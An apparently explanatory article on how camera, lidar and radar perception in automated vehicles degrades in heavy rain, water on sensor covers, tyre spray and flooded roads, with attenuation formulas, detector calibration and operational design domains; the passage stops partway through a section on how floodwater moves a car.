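# How AI perception systems fail and are tested in heavy rain, lightning, power surges and flooding

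## How machines perceive, and what robustness means

A perception system is the set of sensors, electronics and models that turns physical signals into an estimate of a machine's surroundings. Driverless cars, delivery drones, road-junction cameras, trains with obstacle detection and self-steering ships all use one. In a storm, heavy rain weakens and scatters light, standing water hides the road surface, and lightning or a disturbed power supply can damage the electronics or corrupt the data they send. Studying these problems takes sensor physics and electrical engineering as well as machine learning. Most public research concerns the automated driving system (ADS), the hardware and software that does the whole driving task, within set limits, without a human driver.

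### From a pedestrian to the brakes

A car is travelling at 50 km/h on a city street when a pedestrian steps off the kerb 40 metres ahead. The car will cover that distance in just under three seconds. All the information it can get about the pedestrian arrives as light or radio waves.

A camera collects the light that the pedestrian reflects. The light passes through a lens and a mosaic of colour filters to an image sensor, whose pixels turn it into electrical charge, and a processor then rebuilds the full-colour picture (Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, 2026, *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles*). The picture is detailed but two-dimensional, so software has to infer distance from cues such as size. In a camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a person 1.7 metres tall at 40 metres appears about 42 pixels tall.

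Lidar supplies its own light by firing laser pulses. It times each pulse's echo and multiplies half the round-trip time by the speed of light to get the distance. An echo from an object 40 metres away takes about 267 billionths of a second to return, and a timing error of one billionth of a second changes the measured distance by 15 centimetres. Sweeping the beam across the scene builds up a cloud of points, a handful of which may fall on a pedestrian.

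Radar sends out radio waves, typically at 77 to 79 GHz in cars, with a wavelength of about 4 millimetres. A common design sweeps the frequency upward, so that the difference in frequency between the outgoing and returning waves gives the distance. The Doppler shift gives the speed towards or away from the car, and small differences in arrival at several antennas give the direction. Waves this long pass through rain and fog far more easily than light does, but they produce a coarse picture. *All You Need for Object Detection* (2025) rates radar "very good" in adverse weather and both camera and lidar "poor". Possenti and colleagues cite studies in which water and dirt on the radar's cover weakened the signal, so *AD²* (2026) goes too far in describing radar's performance as independent of weather.

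Each sensor's electronics amplify and digitise the signal, timestamp it and send it to a computer. At this point the data consist of brightness values, distances and echoes, and do not yet identify objects such as pedestrians. A neural network trained on many labelled examples then identifies objects by drawing a box around part of the image and assigning it a class, such as "person", and a confidence score.

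Sensor fusion then combines the sensors' measurements. The camera can show that the object is a person, the lidar where the person stands, and the radar how fast the gap is closing. *Integrating Multi-Modal Sensors* (2025) bases the case for fusion on these complementary strengths. Fusion works only if the computer has accurate data on where each sensor points and when it took its measurement. A camera that has shifted by one degree misplaces the pedestrian by 70 centimetres at 40 metres, perhaps enough for the system to locate someone in the road on the pavement. Sensor readings can also conflict, as when the radar returns an echo where the camera image seems to show empty road, so the fusion software needs a rule for which reading to rely on. Possenti and colleagues add that fusion can hide a weakened sensor, since the combined estimate may still look fine.

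The planner, the software that chooses the car's path and speed, receives only the final output of the perception system, such as a person 40 metres ahead walking into the lane. It predicts where the person will be in the next few seconds and decides whether to brake. If any earlier stage loses the pedestrian, the planner will not brake for them.

### What a confidence score is worth

The network's construction does not make the score a probability, although it looks like one. *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts* (2025) explains that the earlier layers compute unrestricted numbers and the last layer converts them to values between zero and one. A detector is calibrated if about 80% of the boxes it scores 0.8 are correct, and likewise for other scores. Detectors often lose calibration when conditions change, according to *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026), and their scores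 can then be too high or too low. By convention, a box usually counts as correct if the area it shares with the true box is more than half of the total area the two cover.

A car cannot brake for every low-confidence detection, so developers set a threshold and discard the boxes that score below it. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (Taylor, Picón and Dhakal, 2026) bases this threshold on how a user weighs false alarms against missed objects. Let λ be the number of false alarms the user would accept to avoid one missed object, and let *p* be the calibrated probability that a box contains something real. Keeping the box adds 1 − *p* expected false alarms. Dropping it adds *p* expected misses, which the user considers as bad as λ*p* false alarms. The box is therefore worth keeping when *p* is at least 1/(1 + λ). For a user who would accept nine false alarms to avoid one miss, the threshold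 is 0.10.

The standard software for YOLO, a popular family of detectors, has a default confidence threshold of 0.25. If a pedestrian scores 0.7 on a dry afternoon and 0.15 in a downpour, the network still produces a box around the person in the rain, but the software discards it before it reaches the planner. A lower threshold would keep that box, along with many boxes around reflections and street furniture. It would still miss some objects. In tests by Taylor and colleagues, 11 to 18% of objects had no matching box even at a threshold of 0.001.

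A detector gives no score to objects it misses, as *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) notes. Calibration error therefore covers only the boxes the detector produces, and a well-calibrated detector can still miss many pedestrians. In *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026) trained five detectors on clear daytime photographs only and tested them in fog, rain, snow and darkness. For YOLO11m, a mid-sized detector, the average gap between score and actual correctness was 0.021 on clear days and 0.014 at night. Its calibration was slightly better at night, even though its detection accuracy had fallen by 54%.

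### Robustness needs a range and a measure

Robustness is performance that stays acceptable over a stated range of conditions. NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), part of the US standards agency's guidance on AI risk, similarly defines it as a system's ability to "maintain its level of performance under a variety of circumstances". Both definitions mean little until someone specifies the conditions and the performance measure. The results of Mahin and colleagues show how much those choices affect whether a system counts as robust.

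The scores below are mean average precision, which runs from zero to one and is higher when a detector finds more of the objects and draws fewer false boxes. Mahin and colleagues averaged it over cars, buses, trucks and people. Their bad-weather average also includes snow, which is not shown in the table.

| Detector | Clear day | Fog | Rain | Night | Bad-weather average | Share of clear-day score kept |
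|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO11m | 0.682 | 0.688 | 0.517 | 0.317 | 0.509 | 75% |
| Faster R-CNN | 0.559 | 0.600 | 0.452 | 0.278 | 0.450 | 80% |
| DETR | 0.280 | 0.271 | 0.181 | 0.104 | 0.192 | 69% |

Mahin and colleagues use the ratio in the last column to rate Faster R-CNN "moderately robust" and YOLO11m "moderately weak". Yet YOLO11m scores higher in all four bad conditions, and loses a larger share of its score only because it started from a higher one. The ratio is a fair measure of how much weather changes a detector's behaviour, but the absolute score is more useful for choosing a detector to find pedestrians in the rain.

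The range of conditions matters just as much. All five detectors look robust if it covers only fog, where none loses more than 3%, but they lose 50 to 63% if it includes night. Averaging over object classes hides further differences. In rain, YOLO11m lost 6% of its score on cars, 24% on people and 52% on buses, and the share of pedestrians it found dropped from 55% to 42%.

The clear-day photographs come from one dataset and the bad-weather photographs from another, so the figures in the table reflect differences in cameras and streets as well as weather. That may be why two of the detectors do better in fog than on a clear day. Some samples are also tiny, with only 23 buses in the fog photographs.

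Taylor and colleagues stress that another drawback of average precision is that it summarizes performance over all thresholds, while a car on the road uses only one. They therefore measured misses at a fixed threshold. A threshold chosen on clear days to miss at most 20% of objects missed 28 to 36% at night. New thresholds for the night images brought misses back down to 20%, but with 43 to 117 false alarms per image. The adjusted detector is robust if judged by its miss rate, but its false alarms make it useless for driving.

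No experiment can settle what counts as "acceptable". According to UN News (2026), a new UN regulation would require an ADS to drive at least as well as a competent human. The regulation is still a draft, but under the United Nations (2026) notice of 30 July, it counts as adopted unless more than a fifth of the contracting parties object within six months. The standard for the whole car also has to be translated into standards for its parts, such as a tolerable miss rate for the camera in rain. ISO 21448, a road-vehicle safety standard from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), recommends breaking down the overall target in this way but, according to *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025), is vague about how to do it.

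### The operational design domain

For automated vehicles, the stated range of conditions is called the operational design domain (ODD). BSI's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023) reproduces the definition from the engineering society SAE, which describes the ODD as the conditions in which a system "is specifically designed to function". These can include road types, places and times of day as well as weather.

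ISO's *Road Vehicles — Test scenarios for automated driving systems* (2022), a draft of the standard published in 2023, shows how specific an ODD can be. If a system can handle only light rain, below 2.5 millimetres an hour, its developer has to state that limit, because an ODD that includes "rainfall" includes every intensity. One limit can depend on another, so a system might drive at up to 70 km/h in dry weather but only 40 km/h in rain. An ODD can also limit duration, for example to no more than two minutes of heavy rain.

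An ODD also has legal weight. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) requires automated parking systems to do the driving within their ODD, at no more than 30 km/h.

The ISO draft acknowledges that no practical operational design domain (ODD) will list everything a vehicle may meet on the road, and it calls for a fallback when conditions fall outside the ODD. The system might switch to a reduced mode, hand over to a human, or seek a minimal risk condition. This is a stable state, usually a stop in a safe place, for when the system cannot continue. So a claim that a system is robust in storms can mean either that it keeps driving acceptably in heavy rain or that it recognises heavy rain as outside its ODD and stops in time. According to Waymo's *What's in the forecast*, the robotaxi company's cars measure rain and fog with their own sensors, and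 its engineers use the data both to improve driving in bad weather and to define the ODD.

Other machines follow the same chain from signal to decision, but their margins for error differ. A train may need hundreds of metres to stop, so its sensors have to detect obstacles much farther away. A drone has to find somewhere to land because it cannot pull over. A ship in open water may have time to react but few places to stop safely, and a roadside camera cannot move to get a better view. Railway engineers have begun to adapt the automotive ODD format to railways. There is much less public evidence on drones, ships and fixed cameras in severe storms, and results from cars can be applied to them only with caution because the distances, speeds and mountings differ.

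### Three routes to the same late braking

Suppose now that the car brakes too late for the pedestrian during a thunderstorm. There are at least three quite different explanations.

The camera may have a fault. In ISO 26262, the road-vehicle standard for malfunctioning electronics, a fault is an abnormal condition. It can produce an error, meaning a wrong value, which can in turn lead to a failure, the end of the intended behaviour. Suppose lightning strikes nearby and a surge, a brief excess of voltage or current, damages the image sensor. A band of the picture goes black, hiding the pedestrian. Better surge protection might have prevented the damage, and replacing the camera will fix it.

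A perception system can also fail when every component works as intended. For example, rain may reduce the contrast so much that the network gives a pedestrian a score of 0.15, and the threshold removes the box. This is a functional insufficiency, meaning a limit of the design. No part is faulty, so the remedy must be a better design or a narrower ODD.

The third possibility is a correct perception followed by a wrong decision. The system locates the pedestrian accurately and detects that the road is wet, but the planner uses a braking distance meant for dry roads. A car travelling at 50 km/h stops in about 14 metres if it decelerates at 7 m/s², but needs about 24 metres if the wet surface limits it to 4 m/s². If the planner starts braking only when the pedestrian is 20 metres away, the car cannot stop in time, and a better camera would not change that.

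Researchers do not always use these terms consistently. Possenti and colleagues use "fault" for rain and glare as well as for broken parts, though they note that the strict ISO sense covers only defects in hardware, calibration and software. ISO 21448 covers decision-making as well as perception, so the planner's mistake would also count as a functional insufficiency. Under the standard, such insufficiencies should not be treated as equivalent to faults, because they call for different measures. The two can also occur together. For example, rainwater can seep through a worn seal and short a circuit board, causing a fault in a sensor that also has to work in the rain.

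The car's final movement alone cannot show which of these explanations is correct, so Yan, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested the links one at a time in *ObsDriveBench*. They gave real camera, lidar and radar data from bad weather to vision-language models, which answer questions about images. They then asked the models what each sensor could detect, where objects were, and what the car should do. Many models chose a cautious action but often could not identify where the danger was or which path was safe. A test that scored only the final manoeuvre would have passed these models whenever caution was correct.

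## Heavy rain in the air and water on the sensor

Rain interferes with a sensor by filling the air in front of it and by collecting on its lens or cover. Physicists have workable formulas for the rain in the air, and most models of lidar in rain include only that effect. Wind-tunnel tests suggest that water on the cover often impairs the sensor more than rain in the air does.

Any loss of detection range is more dangerous on a wet road, where cars need more distance to brake. *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula for stopping distance. For a car travelling at 100 km/h with a one-second reaction time, the result is 81 metres on dry asphalt and 188 metres on wet asphalt. The wet figure is based on poor grip, with a friction coefficient of 0.25. With a coefficient of 0.4, the distance would be 128 metres.

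### Rain rate, drop size and wavelength

Rain rate is the depth of water that falls in an hour. At 25 mm/h, each square metre of road receives 25 litres an hour. Labels such as "light" and "heavy" are unreliable. *Predicting the Influence of Adverse Weather on Pedestrian Detection* (Weihmayr, Sezgin and colleagues, 2024) calls 16 mm/h heavy rain, while *Safe Autonomous Driving in Adverse Weather* (Sezgin, Vriesman and colleagues, 2023) calls it light, although both teams worked in the same test hall. Rates above 50 mm/h are rare even in the tropics, according to *Perception and Sensing for Autonomous Vehicles Under Adverse Weather Conditions* (2021).

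Two showers with the same rain rate can have quite different drop sizes. In a common model, the Marshall-Palmer distribution, the number of drops falls exponentially with diameter, and large drops become more common as the rain gets heavier. A typical raindrop is about 1 millimetre across.

A raindrop's effect on a sensor's beam depends on the drop's size relative to the wavelength. Many automotive lidars use near-infrared light of 905 nanometres. A 1-millimetre drop is about 1,100 times as wide as that wavelength, and it bends or reflects almost any light that strikes it. Car radar uses 4-millimetre radio waves, which are close in size to the larger raindrops, and drops of that size scatter and absorb these waves well.

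Fog blocks light well but barely affects radar. Its droplets are roughly a hundredth of a millimetre across, so they present a hundred times as much surface to a beam of light as the same amount of water in 1-millimetre drops. Radar waves pass almost undisturbed because the droplets are much smaller than the radar's wavelength.

### How much laser light comes back

Suppose a lidar pulse strikes a wall, or anything else wide enough to catch the whole beam. Engineers call this an extended target, and a simplified equation gives the power of its echo:

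*P* = *C* × *ρ* × exp(−2*αR*) / *R*²

Here *P* is the received power, *R* the distance to the target and *ρ* the target's reflectivity, the share of light it reflects. The constant *C* covers the lidar's properties, such as laser power and receiver area. The extinction coefficient *α* is the rate, per metre, at which rain removes light from the beam. The exponent contains a 2 because the light crosses the rain twice, and the equation divides by *R*² because the reflected light spreads out on its way back. *Lidar Light Scattering Augmentation (LISA)* (Kilic, Hegde and colleagues, 2021) uses this equation, without the constant, to add simulated rain to lidar recordings.

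They compare their own calculation of the attenuation with a published law, *α* = 1.45 × *r*^0.64 decibels per kilometre, where *r* is the rain rate in mm/h. The law comes within 25% of measured values. Decibels are logarithmic, so a loss of 3 dB halves the power and a loss of 10 dB leaves a tenth of it.

At 25 mm/h the law gives an attenuation of 11.4 dB/km, or 0.0026 per metre. The echo from a target 100 metres away then has exp(−2 × 0.0026 × 100), or 59%, of its dry-weather strength. At 100 mm/h the attenuation rises to 27.6 dB/km, or 0.0064 per metre, and the echo falls to 28%. In dry air, moving the target back to 130 metres would weaken the echo as much as the 25 mm/h rain does, and moving it back to 189 metres would weaken it as much as the 100 mm/h rain.

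By the same equation, a lidar that can just detect a certain target at 200 metres in dry air would detect it at up to 139 metres in 25 mm/h of rain and 104 metres in 100 mm/h. A vehicle travelling at 100 km/h on a wet road needs more than 104 metres to stop, even with the better grip. Rain also makes the distance measurements less precise. In the model of Kilic and colleagues, random distance error grows as the signal-to-noise ratio falls, and an echo at 28% of its normal strength has nearly twice the usual error.

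Other attenuation figures give different results. Under the law that Weihmayr and colleagues use for lidar, 65% of the echo would remain at 25 mm/h and 34% at 100 mm/h. *Perception and Sensing for Autonomous Vehicles Under Adverse Weather Conditions* gives about 35 dB/km at 25 mm/h, which would leave only 20%. This figure is hard to reconcile with the other two, and a designer who relied on it would expect lidar to perform much worse in rain.

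Weihmayr and colleagues checked their predictions against a pedestrian dummy in artificial rain. They recorded it for five seconds at each of eight distances from 3 to 44 metres, in dry air and in rain of 16 and 98 mm/h. They counted the dummy as detected if the lidar returned an average of at least ten recurring points from it. The attenuation model predicted the lidar's detection range closely. They had to raise the rain attenuation by only 6% or 16% (the paper gives both figures) to match the measurements.

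Other experiments fit the theory less well. *From Nominal Intensity to Equivalent Rainfall* (Xia, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reviews four lidar tests in artificial rain. In two, rain reduced both the number of points on the target and the strength of the echoes. In a third, at 20 to 40 mm/h, the echoes weakened but the number of points hardly changed. In the fourth, the number of points fell as the rain increased, then partly recovered at 120 mm/h, which the experimenters attributed to a change of nozzles that altered the drops. The actual rain rate can also differ from the stated one. At one outdoor facility, rain with a nominal rate of 50 mm/h measured 31 mm/h.

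### False points from drops

Rain scatters some of the lidar beam straight back to the sensor. If this backscatter is strong enough, the lidar reports a point in empty air.

The simulation by Kilic and colleagues shows why such points cluster near the sensor. For each laser beam, the program places large drops at random along the path, calculates the echo from each, and compares the strongest with the echo from the real target. If the drop's echo is stronger, a false point at the drop's position replaces the true one. If neither echo reaches the detection threshold, the point disappears. Otherwise the true point stays, with a weaker echo and a less certain distance.

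A lidar beam widens as it travels, so a distant drop catches only a small share of it. If the beam widens by 3 millimetres per metre, a 2-millimetre drop 1 metre from the lidar covers 44% of it. If the drop reflects 2% of the light that hits it, its echo is about 44 times as strong as the echo from a wall 50 metres away that reflects half the light, ignoring attenuation. At 5 metres, the drop's echo is 625 times weaker than at 1 metre, and the wall's echo is 14 times as strong as the drop's.

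Sezgin and colleagues found the same pattern in the test hall. The nearest point their lidar detected was usually on the ground in dry air, but in rain it was on a drop in the air very close to the sensor.

Whether a lidar reports a raindrop also depends on its settings. In the beam just described, a lidar that reports only the strongest echo would ignore the drop at 5 metres, but one that reports the first echo above its threshold might not. Pao, Howorth and colleagues (2024), in *Investigation of Automotive LiDAR Vision in Rain from Material and Optical Perspectives*, still chose the first echo for their tests because a car most needs to avoid the nearest object. Enough false points from raindrops may together look like an obstacle and make the car brake unnecessarily, and each one may also replace a point on a real pedestrian.

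### Contrast and streaks in the camera image

Light from a pedestrian crosses the rain only once to reach a camera. If the lidar law holds roughly for visible light, 90% of the light from a pedestrian 40 metres away arrives undisturbed in rain of 25 mm/h, and 78% in rain of 100 mm/h. The drops also scatter light from the sky into the lens, which makes dark clothes look paler. If this scattered light roughly replaces what the rain removed, contrast falls by 10% at 25 mm/h and 22% at 100 mm/h. For a pedestrian 100 metres away, contrast would fall by 23% and 47%.

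Raindrops close to the camera appear as streaks. A drop falling at 7 metres per second moves 7 centimetres during a 0.01-second exposure. If it is 2 millimetres wide and 2 metres from a camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels, it leaves a streak one pixel wide and 35 pixels long, almost the height of a pedestrian 40 metres away in the same image. Longer exposures at night produce longer, fainter streaks.

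Sezgin and colleagues recorded a white car as it approached from 20 metres and ran the detector YOLOv5 on the images. Even 16 mm/h of rain made the images less sharp, but in daylight the detector's confidence scores stayed close to those in dry conditions. In the dark hall, lit only by the car's own lights, the scores were much lower and the detector often missed the car. Vassilev and colleagues likewise found, mainly in simulated scenes, that fog and a low sun reduced detectors' performance most. The dim light of a storm may therefore impair camera-based detection more than the raindrops in the air do.

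A single contrast value for the whole image can be misleading because it does not measure whether the car stands out from its background. Sezgin and colleagues found the highest overall contrast in daytime fog, the daylight condition in which the detector did worst.

### Radar at 77 GHz

Radio engineers calculate rain loss with a formula from the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency. ITU's *Specific attenuation model for rain for use in prediction methods* (2005), which ITU still lists as in force, gives it as

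*γ* = *k* × *r*^*a*

where *γ* is the attenuation in dB/km, *r* is again the rain rate in mm/h, and *k* and *a* depend on the radio frequency and on the wave's polarisation, the direction in which its electric field oscillates. For horizontally polarised waves at 77 GHz, *k* is 1.1320 and *a* is 0.7177. The result is 11.4 dB/km at 25 mm/h and 30.9 dB/km at 100 mm/h. Vertical polarisation gives slightly less.

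The table compares these losses with the lidar's. In the last row, each sensor is assumed to detect its target at up to 200 metres in dry air.

| | Lidar, 25 mm/h | Radar, 25 mm/h | Lidar, 100 mm/h | Radar, 100 mm/h |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attenuation, one way | 11.4 dB/km | 11.4 dB/km | 27.6 dB/km | 30.9 dB/km |
| Share of echo left, target at 100 m | 59% | 59% | 28% | 24% |
| Range in rain | 139 m | 162 m | 104 m | 127 m |

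By these formulas, rain weakens a radar signal about as much as a lidar signal. *Radars for Autonomous Driving* (2023) modelled both sensors over 200 metres and found a similar result. Radar lost slightly more signal than lidar in rain, though neither loss was large, and lidar lost more in fog. Radio waves do pass through fog far more easily than light, but the formulas do not support the common belief that this holds for rain too.

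Radar still keeps more of its range. Its waves spread out on the way to a small target as well as on the way back, so the echo falls with the fourth power of distance, rather than the square as with lidar. A small reduction in distance therefore recovers a lot of signal. To make up for a loss of 6 dB, a target has to come 50% closer to the lidar but only 29% closer to the radar, ignoring the lower rain loss over the shorter path.

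The ITU formula has no term for drop size, so its predictions in extreme rain can be off by tens of decibels per kilometre.

Rain also reflects radio waves back to the radar, and engineers call these unwanted echoes clutter. *Obstacle Detection at Level Crossings under Adverse Weather Conditions* (2026), a survey of sensors for railway crossings, compares their power with that of the target's echo. A radar cannot separate echoes from within the same small cell of air, so the target has to compete with all the rain in its cell. For a beam *θ* radians wide and a pulse of duration *τ*, a cell at distance *R* has a volume of about π*θ*²*R*²*cτ*/8, where *c* is the speed of light. Let *σ*ₜ be the target's radar cross-section, a measure of how strongly it reflects, and *σ*ᵢ the cross-section of the rain per cubic metre. The ratio of the target's echo to the rain's is then

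*S*ₜ / *S*ᵦ = 8*σ*ₜ / (π*θ*²*R*²*cτσ*ᵢ)

Doubling the distance cuts the ratio to a quarter, because the cell then holds four times as much rain. A narrower beam or finer distance resolution makes the cell smaller and raises the ratio.

In absolute terms, rain echoes are strongest close to the radar. Sezgin and colleagues detected them out to about 5 metres in 16 mm/h of rain and 11 metres in 98 mm/h. They could still separate the test car from the rain by its speed, but a car that slows down at short range can fall within the drops' velocity range. In the heaviest rain, Weihmayr and colleagues recorded more radar points within 15 metres than they expected, even though their radar kept only recurring detections. The higher count does not mean that the radar measured the pedestrian better.

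Rain can therefore affect radar, although radar did well in both sets of tests. Sezgin and colleagues' radar returned many points from the car in every condition, with the fewest in 98 mm/h of rain. Weihmayr and colleagues had to correct their radar model by a constant amount but needed no further correction for the weather. *Systematic Categorization of Influencing Factors on Radar-Based Perception* (2021) found no attenuation strong enough to prevent detections, but it cites other work in which intense rain shortened a radar's range.

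The distances in the test hall were too short to show how much heavy rain weakens radar echoes from distant targets. By the ITU formula, rain at 98 mm/h removes 24% of the echo from a target at 20 metres, 46% at 44 metres and 88% at 150 metres. A radar that passes a test in a hall can therefore still fail to detect a distant car on a motorway.

Some experiments assume from the start that rain does not affect radar. In *4D Radar Meets LiDAR and Camera*, Yazgan, Hamdard and colleagues (2026) tested cars that share sensor data in simulated rain of 12 and 40 mm/h. They degraded the lidar data with LISA but left the radar data unchanged, saying that no validated model of radar degradation existed. The ITU formula does cover one part of that degradation, attenuation. For a target at 140 metres, the edge of their test area, rain of 40 mm/h would leave 36% of the radar's echo and 37% of the lidar's.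 Their simulation therefore shows how useful a radar unaffected by rain would be, not how well a real one works in rain. They also tested their method on real recordings from trucks, and those tests do not have this problem.

### Water on the cover

A falling raindrop crosses a narrow laser beam in about a millisecond, but a drop on the sensor's cover can stay for seconds at the point where the beam is narrowest. A drop of 10 microlitres, roughly the volume of a large raindrop, is about 3.4 millimetres wide when it rests on a surface as a half-sphere. The mirrors in some lidars are only a few millimetres across (Pao et al., 2024), so a single drop can cover the whole beam. Its curved surface then acts as a lens and bends the light away from its path.

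Driving puts more water on a forward-facing sensor cover, because the car runs into drops that would otherwise land ahead of it. Pao, Li and Agelin-Chaab (2022), in *Wind-Driven Rain Effects on Automotive Camera and LiDAR Performances*, put the perceived rain rate at 1.4 times the natural rate at 50 km/h, 4 times at 75 km/h and 10 times at 100 km/h. The last figure looks high, because simple geometry gives about twice the natural rate at 50 km/h and four times at 100 km/h if drops fall at 7 metres per second.

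In a wind tunnel test, researchers blew rain at a camera and a simple one-beam lidar behind a clear acrylic cover. The camera's picture lost focus as either the rain or the simulated speed increased. In heavy rain at a simulated 100 km/h, which produced a perceived rain rate of 194 mm/h, only small areas of the picture stayed sharp. The lidar's distance errors also grew with the amount of water. For the same amount of water, though, a higher wind speed reduced those errors, probably because it pushed drops out of the narrow beam sooner. Faster wind didn't help the camera because its view was so wide that moving drops stayed in the picture.

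The shape water takes on a sensor matters as much as the amount. Engineers describe a surface by its contact angle, the angle at which the edge of a drop meets the surface. Water spreads into a film on a hydrophilic surface, where the angle is small, and forms beads on a hydrophobic one, where the angle exceeds 90 degrees. Above about 150 degrees, the surface is superhydrophobic and most drops bounce or roll off.

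*A Multivariable Model for Predicting Automotive LiDAR Visibility Under Driving-In-Rain Conditions* (2026) reports tests of more than 35 cover materials in wind-driven rain. The researchers counted how many points a lidar returned from a target 3.3 metres away. Superhydrophobic covers kept most of the points. Hydrophilic covers did moderately well, because water forms a film on them that bends light only slightly, but they lost more points as the rain increased. Ordinary hydrophobic covers, which are moderately water-repellent, were the worst choice for this type of lidar, although water-repellent coatings help on windscreens. They did badly in almost any rain because small rounded drops clung to them.

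Rain in the air cannot explain these losses. Li, Pao and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Automotive Sensor Perception in Rain*, simulated perceived rates from 23 to 801 mm/h in a wind tunnel at the same university. A lidar that times pulses went nearly blind behind covers with contact angles between 70 and 110 degrees. Yet according to the lidar law, about 85% of the echo would remain even if rain at 801 mm/h had filled the whole path to a target 3.3 metres away. The law may not be reliable at that rate, but its error would have to be enormous for rain in the air to account for the loss.

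Li and colleagues also tested a lidar that, like the radar described earlier, sends out a continuous beam of changing frequency. It had the opposite weakness. Separate drops did it little harm, but a film of water on a hydrophilic cover could almost blind it, especially at wind speeds above 75 km/h, which flattened the drops into a sheet. Li and colleagues think the film disturbs the phase of the light, which this lidar uses to calculate distance. They expect radar, too, to have little trouble with scattered drops and much more with a continuous layer of water on its cover. A cover that suits one kind of lidar may therefore be a poor choice for another. Superhydrophobic covers did comparatively well with both, although each test lasted only two minutes, too short to show much about how a coating wears.

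Wind-tunnel results also need some caution because studies simulate heavy rain at different rates. Li and colleagues used 801 mm/h for heavy rain at 100 km/h, about four times the rate that the 2022 study used under the same label. Neither number is a settled estimate of the rate at which a car meets water in a storm.

Outdoor evidence supports the same conclusion. Sabry, Gorospe and Olaverri-Monreal (2026), in *A Cost-Effective and Climate-Resilient Air Pressure System for Rain Effect Reduction*, mounted a camera on the outside of a car and recorded a pedestrian in December rain. A small detector, YOLOv4-tiny, found the pedestrian in every frame in dry weather with a clear lens, but in only 8.3% of frames in the rain. Blowing a curtain of air across the lens raised this to 41.6%. The air curtain could not thin the rain between the camera and the pedestrian, so the improvement must have come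 from keeping water off the lens. The experiment was small, with 100 seconds of recording per condition, and the paper does not state the rain rate. A stronger detector might have missed the pedestrian less often.

Nearly all of these measurements come from cars. A fixed camera at a road junction or railway crossing is hit only by natural rain, including what the wind blows onto it, but it has no airflow from driving to clear the drops. The net effect of these two differences is an open question and probably depends on the site.

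### Spray and wet roads

Tyres throw up water from the road, often as a cloud of fine drops. The same amount of water blocks more light as fine drops than as coarse ones, because drops a tenth as wide have ten times the total cross-sectional area. *A Multivariable Model for Predicting Automotive LiDAR Visibility Under Driving-In-Rain Conditions* notes that lidar performs differently in tyre spray and in natural rain even when the amount of water is the same. A car close behind a lorry may also drive through spray continuously, even after the rain has stopped.

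Spray is harder for software to filter out than falling rain, because it forms a compact cloud that moves with a vehicle. In lidar data, the cloud may appear as a cluster of points that resembles a solid object, and it may hide the vehicle that produced it. Spray can also cause false radar detections, according to *Systematic Categorization of Influencing Factors on Radar-Based Perception*. There are fewer controlled measurements of spray than of rain. The wind-tunnel model of lidar covers has a term for drop size, but the researchers have not yet fitted it to spray, and Weihmayr and colleagues leave spray to future work.

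Water on the road also reduces the light that returns to a lidar. Dry asphalt is rough and scatters light in all directions, so some of it reaches the sensor, but smooth water acts more like a mirror. Sezgin and colleagues mounted their lidar 75 centimetres above the road. From that height, the beam meets the surface 10 metres ahead at an angle of only about 4 degrees, and still water reflects more than half the light forward, away from the sensor. In the test hall, the number of lidar points on the ground fell from about 14,000 in dry conditions to 8,000 in rain, and Sezgin and colleagues name puddles as one cause.

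The reflected beam may strike another car and return by the same route. The lidar calculates positions as if light had travelled in a straight line, so it places the point below the road surface. Cameras have a similar problem because wet asphalt reflects headlights, brake lights and traffic signals, which then appear a second time, upside down. At night these reflections can be brighter than the lane markings around them.

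A system can infer from missing ground points that the road is wet, but not whether the water is a harmless film or a deep pool, because a smooth water surface deflects the beam the same way at any depth.

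## Flooded roads: detecting water without knowing its depth

Whether a car can cross a flooded road depends largely on the water's depth, which its sensors rarely show. Most cars can drive slowly through 10 centimetres of still water, and many float in 60. Waymo's robotaxis had this problem repeatedly in 2026, and in one case a robotaxi drove into a flood it had detected.

### Why muddy water hides its depth

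The mirror effect that reduces the number of lidar points from a wet road grows stronger with distance because the beam meets the water at a shallower angle. At 40 mph (64 km/h), a car with a one-second reaction time needs about 58 metres to stop if the wet surface limits braking to 4 m/s². For a lidar 2 metres above a level road, still water at that distance reflects about 80% of the light away from the car, compared with 30% at 10 metres.

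The gap that floodwater leaves in lidar data is therefore most complete at the distance where a fast car would have to start braking. Fresh black asphalt or a dip in the road can leave a similar gap.

Little of the light that enters the water comes back. Clear water absorbs about half of a 905-nanometre beam every 10 centimetres. Because the beam crosses the water at a slant, it would travel about 90 centimetres down and back in a pool 30 centimetres deep, and roughly 0.2% of it would survive. Clear water absorbs little green light, so surveyors can map shallow seabeds from aircraft with green lasers, but the mud in floodwater scatters that light. Radar cannot reach the bottom either, because water absorbs 77 GHz waves within about a millimetre.

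A camera looking at distant water mostly records a reflection of the sky, trees and buildings. Stereo cameras, which measure distance by comparing two views, can mistake this reflection for a hole because a mirror image appears as far below the surface as the real object stands above it. The reflection of a 6-metre tree can therefore make a puddle look like a 6-metre hole. Closer to the car, the reflection weakens and the camera records the water's own colour. Once the water is too cloudy for light to reach the bottom and return, the camera cannot distinguish a depth of 20 centimetres from one of 2 metres.

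Polarising filters help a camera find water because light reflected from water oscillates more strongly in the horizontal direction than light from dry asphalt. The camera still detects only the water's surface, not its depth.

Objects standing in the water can indicate roughly how deep it is, but only at the spot where they stand. A kerb is often about 15 centimetres high, and water that reaches the centre of a car's wheel is about 30 centimetres deep. Some Land Rovers calculate the depth using ultrasonic sensors in their door mirrors, which measure the distance down to the water, but the car must already be in the flood for this to work.

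### How much water moves a car

Floodwater lifts a car while pushing it sideways. For example, a 2,000-kilogram car might have a flat, watertight underside of 5 square metres, 15 centimetres above the road. In water 40 centimetres deep, the car would displace 1.25 cubic metres, which would take 1,250 kilograms off the tyres. If the friction coefficient is 0.3, the remaining 750 kilograms would give the tyres about 2,200 newtons of grip.

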